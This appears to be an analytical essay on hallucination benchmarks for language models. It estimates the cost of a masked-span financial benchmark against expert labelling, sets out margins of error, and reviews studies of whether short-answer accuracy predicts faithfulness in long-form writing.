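Zhang and colleagues do not report what their benchmark cost, but the number of tokens their judges processed can be roughly estimated. In the pilot, the judges examined 1,124 spans and unanimously approved 287, or one in 3.9. At that rate, they would have had to examine about 9,400 spans to find the main part's 2,406 blanks. The average context is 12,843 characters long, or about 3,200 tokens if a token is four characters. With three judges and a separate request for each span, the total is about 90 million tokens, or 38,000 per surviving blank.

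The real total is probably closer to 44 million. The judges' prompt covers all the highlighted spans in a sentence at once, and the program drew ten sentences from each of the 453 reports, so each judge needed about 4,530 requests instead of 9,400.

The table shows the cost of both versions at the rates that Rykov and colleagues give for GPT-4o, $4 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, with an assumed 150 tokens written by a judge about each span. The expert costs are based on an assumed two minutes per judgement and two hourly rates, the $35 that *FinQA* reports and the $60 average for American annotators in *ConvFinQA* (2022), a later dataset of financial conversations.

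| Work | Amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, one request per sentence | 44 million input tokens | $240 |
| Three models, one request per span | 90 million input tokens | $430 |
| Two experts judge every candidate span | 628 hours | $22,000–$38,000 |
| Two experts judge the pilot's 1,124 spans | 75 hours | $2,600–$4,500 |
| One expert checks the 2,406 surviving blanks | 80 hours | $2,800–$4,800 |
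| Experts write 2,406 new questions | 3.4 minutes each | $4,800–$8,200 |

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had different prices, and tables full of numbers often need more tokens than prose of the same length. If the judges wrote 1,000 tokens about each span, the higher estimate for the filter would rise to about $800. If experts needed only 30 seconds per span, having them judge every candidate would still cost at least $5,500, several times as much as the filter.

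Few builders would pay experts to judge 9,400 spans and throw away three quarters of them when those experts could write questions instead. FinQA's experts earned about $2 for each question, including the calculation and the evidence for it. At that rate, 2,406 questions would cost about $4,800 before checking. FAITH's filter and pilot together would cost about 60% of that at the same hourly wage, so the first edition of a masked-span benchmark is only moderately cheaper than a hand-written one.

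The savings grow when the builder makes a second edition. If the same judges still work well on the new reports, the builder can reuse the pilot, and each new blank costs 10 to 18 cents, while a new hand-written question still costs at least $2.

The cost difference is even larger when testing a new model, because FAITH needs no new labels. RAGTruth's labels cover only the responses of six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Adding a model on equal terms would mean labeling 2,965 new responses, which would cost about $5,000 if two annotators each spent two minutes per response. A trained detector could label them more cheaply, but its errors would affect the comparison.

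### More blanks or better ones

A larger benchmark gives a more precise score. Claude Sonnet 4 filled 95.6% of blanks correctly. At that accuracy, a score from 2,406 independent blanks has a 95% margin of error of ±0.8 percentage points.

FAITH's blanks are not independent, so the true margin is wider. The usual correction is

margin = 1.96 √( a(1 − a)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] )

where a is the accuracy, n the number of blanks and m the average number of blanks per report, here 5.3. The last term, ρ, measures how similar the results within a report are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if a model always gets all of a report's blanks right or all of them wrong. The margin is 0.8 points when ρ is 0, 1.0 when it is 0.1, and 1.9 when it is 1.

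Zhang and colleagues don't give enough detail to calculate ρ. An analyst who had the result for each blank could avoid the formula by drawing 453 companies at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score, then repeating both steps a few thousand times. The spread of those scores gives the margin.

Processing more reports with the same program and filter should leave the share of faulty blanks about the same. The table uses the 3.8% noise rate from the pilot and treats the blanks as independent.

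| Blanks | Margin from sampling, in points | Points lost if no model matches a faulty blank |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±2.3 | 3.8 |
| 2,406 | ±0.8 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | ±0.4 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | ±0.1 | 3.8 |

The two errors are equal at only about 110 blanks. With more blanks than that, noise from faulty blanks is the larger problem when estimating a strong model's true error rate. It matters less for ranking models, because all the models usually lose the same point on a faulty blank.

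Leftover money is better spent on checking the blanks than on adding more. Doubling FAITH would cost another $240 to $430 and reduce the margin of error from about 0.8 points to 0.6. Having one expert check all the surviving blanks would cost up to $4,800 but could remove most of the faulty ones. This is still far cheaper than having two experts label every candidate, because the models have already discarded most of the bad spans.

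Small human-labelled datasets have the opposite problem. In FaithBench's first version, 39.34% of GPT-4o's summaries contained a clear and unwanted hallucination, compared with 44.26% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These percentages fit 24 and 27 out of 61 summaries, so GPT-4o leads by three summaries, and each score has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Bao and colleagues say that annotation took too much labour for them to test more model sizes from the same family.

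### Errors that a blank cannot contain

One model response in RAGTruth is about preparing for an ultrasound. A source passage recommends 3D scans between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The response recommends booking between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures". Both the date range and the mention of the best pictures come from the source, but the response combines them incorrectly.

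A fill-in-the-blank test would probably miss this error. If a benchmark hid the dates in "the best pictures are between [MASK]", the model could look up the sentence's subject and copy "24 and 30 weeks". The unmasked text already determines what the sentence claims. In free writing, the model has to produce the claim itself, and can get it wrong even if it can find every figure.

A model filling in a blank also has no opportunity to add a claim that nobody asked for. Niu and colleagues divided hallucinations into those that conflict with the source and those that add unsupported information, and found the second kind much more common. In their examples, a model names a local police officer whom the source doesn't name, or states without evidence that a restaurant takes credit cards. Models made the most errors when they described businesses from structured data, and 68.6% of those responses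 contained a hallucination. For instance, some models read an empty field as "no" when it meant only that the information was missing.

Human annotators can mark all of these and distinguish harmful additions from harmless ones. Bao and colleagues label text "benign" if the source doesn't support it but a reader would accept it from common knowledge or logic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of their ten models if only unwanted hallucinations count, but shares seventh place if benign and questionable ones count too.

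This flexibility makes the labels less consistent. When FaithBench's annotators first worked alone, their agreement was sometimes as low as zero. It rose considerably after they discussed their disagreements, although nobody had to change their labels. The discussion may have corrected oversights, but it also means the final judgements weren't independent.

Huang and Lane argue for human-labelled spans in SHAM-Bench because a label on a particular phrase shows an editor or a training program what to fix, which a single score for the response cannot do. Combining several datasets also reveals which detectors fail outside their training data. They want a benchmark that reflects the errors of modern models, but only part of SHAM-Bench does. Zhou and colleagues' data make up 38% of the examples, and Huang and Lane acknowledge that systems older than today's language models generated much of that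 data.

They also did no quality control on the labels they collected, though their results suggest that some was needed. GPT-5-mini, used as a detector, missed 2,524 of 10,066 human-marked spans entirely, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of these misses to mistakes by the human annotators. That would be about 1,600 spans, or 16% of all the human labels, not counting any mistakes among the spans that GPT-5-mini did find. Nobody checked GPT-5.4's attributions by hand, and it may miss the same subtle errors as GPT-5-mini. Even if half of the labels it attributed to annotator mistakes were actually correct, 8% of all the labels would be faulty.

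Hand-written datasets can contain errors too, and they go out of date. TruthfulQA uses hand-written questions to test whether models repeat common falsehoods. Bang and colleagues found incorrect gold answers in it, and concluded that it no longer separates models well because models have been trained on its questions.

HalluLens avoids the second problem by writing new questions for each run. To keep the difficulty steady, it sorts Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how central they are in the network of links between pages, and draws 500 pages from each group. Over three runs, a model's results varied by about one point on average. But the questions test memory, so HalluLens works only for subjects that were probably in the models' training data. It also needs a second model to grade the replies, and that model judged correctness accurately 95.56% of the time.

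Masking can produce new questions just as easily, and it also works on documents that no model has seen. Zhang and colleagues recommend it to companies that want to test models on their own confidential reports. A bank could build such a test without showing its reports to outside annotators, but the filter still sends every table to three models. The bank would need either permission to share the data with the models' developers or the ability to run three capable models on its own computers. It would also need a new pilot, because the error rates from public 10-Ks may not apply to internal documents.

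Masking is the better choice for a bank that mainly wants to know whether a model can copy and calculate figures from its tables. If the model will write reports for clients, the bank also needs people to read some of the model's output, because a fill-in-the-blank test would never detect an unsupported explanation of why profits fell.

### From blanks to free writing

Reading a model's writing would matter less if its scores on filling in blanks predicted how often it hallucinates in its own writing. No published study appears to have tested this for FAITH or any similar benchmark of chat models. The closest evidence comes from other short tests.

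*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) describes a test called FACTOR, made from existing text. The model being tested is given the beginning of a document and four versions of the next sentence: the original and three that another model has falsified. It passes if it gives the original the highest average probability per token. As in masking, the right answer comes from the document.

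They then compared two older models, GPT-J 6B and OPT-66B, in free writing. The two predicted Wikipedia text almost equally well, but OPT-66B scored higher on FACTOR, at 57.7% against 53.5%. Each model continued a text from just before the fact being tested, and people judged whether the continuation got that fact right. OPT-66B was also more accurate here, with 38.8% of the continuations that mentioned the fact being true, against 24.8% for GPT-J.

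Two models are too few to establish a general relationship, and the individual results show only a loose connection. When OPT-66B had preferred the true sentence to a false one, it wrote a true continuation 46.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% when it had preferred the false sentence. Failing the test was therefore a better predictor of a false continuation than passing was of a true one. These percentages exclude the more than half of all continuations that didn't mention the fact.

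*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small models on 3,000 facts, asking about each fact separately and then in a longer question that covered five related facts. For nearly every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong in 73–78% of cases. That is well above chance, since a model that got 40% of the facts right each time would match in only 52% of cases if the two results were unrelated. Some of the mismatches are grading errors, since the model that graded the answers disagreed with a human on 8.0% of the short answers and 5.2% of the long ones.

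Almost all the models were less accurate in the longer answers, so a short test would make them look more reliable than they are. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact in a long question to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of handling several requests at once. The later facts could also be harder, and comparing these results with the separate answers to the same facts would show whether they are. They also found that a model was more likely to get a fact right after several correct answers, and wrong after several errors. They interpret this as errors leading to more errors, but half their topics are popular and half are obscure, so a run of correct answers may only mean that the topic is easier for the model.

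HalluLens has both a short test and a long one, so 13 models can be compared on the two. A model's error rate on the short questions it attempted has a correlation of −0.60 with the share of supported claims in its long answers. Models that made fewer errors in short answers tended to write more accurate long ones, but there were large exceptions. Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest error rate on short questions, at 26.8%, yet only 56.9% of the claims in its long answers were supported. GPT-4o had an error rate of 45.2% on short questions, but 71.0% of its long-answer claims were supported. Llama refused more than half of the short questions and GPT-4o only 4%, so Llama may have attempted mainly the ones it knew. With 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.9.

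Detectors show a similar gap. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise hallucinated words. On long text, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding more short examples helped but did not close the gap. Training on long text carried over better to short answers, where the two kinds of probe differed by less than 0.05.

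Apart from the work on probes, these studies measure what models remember, while FAITH measures how well they read tables. In a direct test, a dozen models could each fill the blanks in FAITH's reports and use the same tables to write a paragraph about each of 50 companies. Experts could then mark the unsupported claims in the 600 paragraphs. If two experts each spent five minutes on every paragraph, the labelling would take 100 hours and cost between $3,500 and $6,000.
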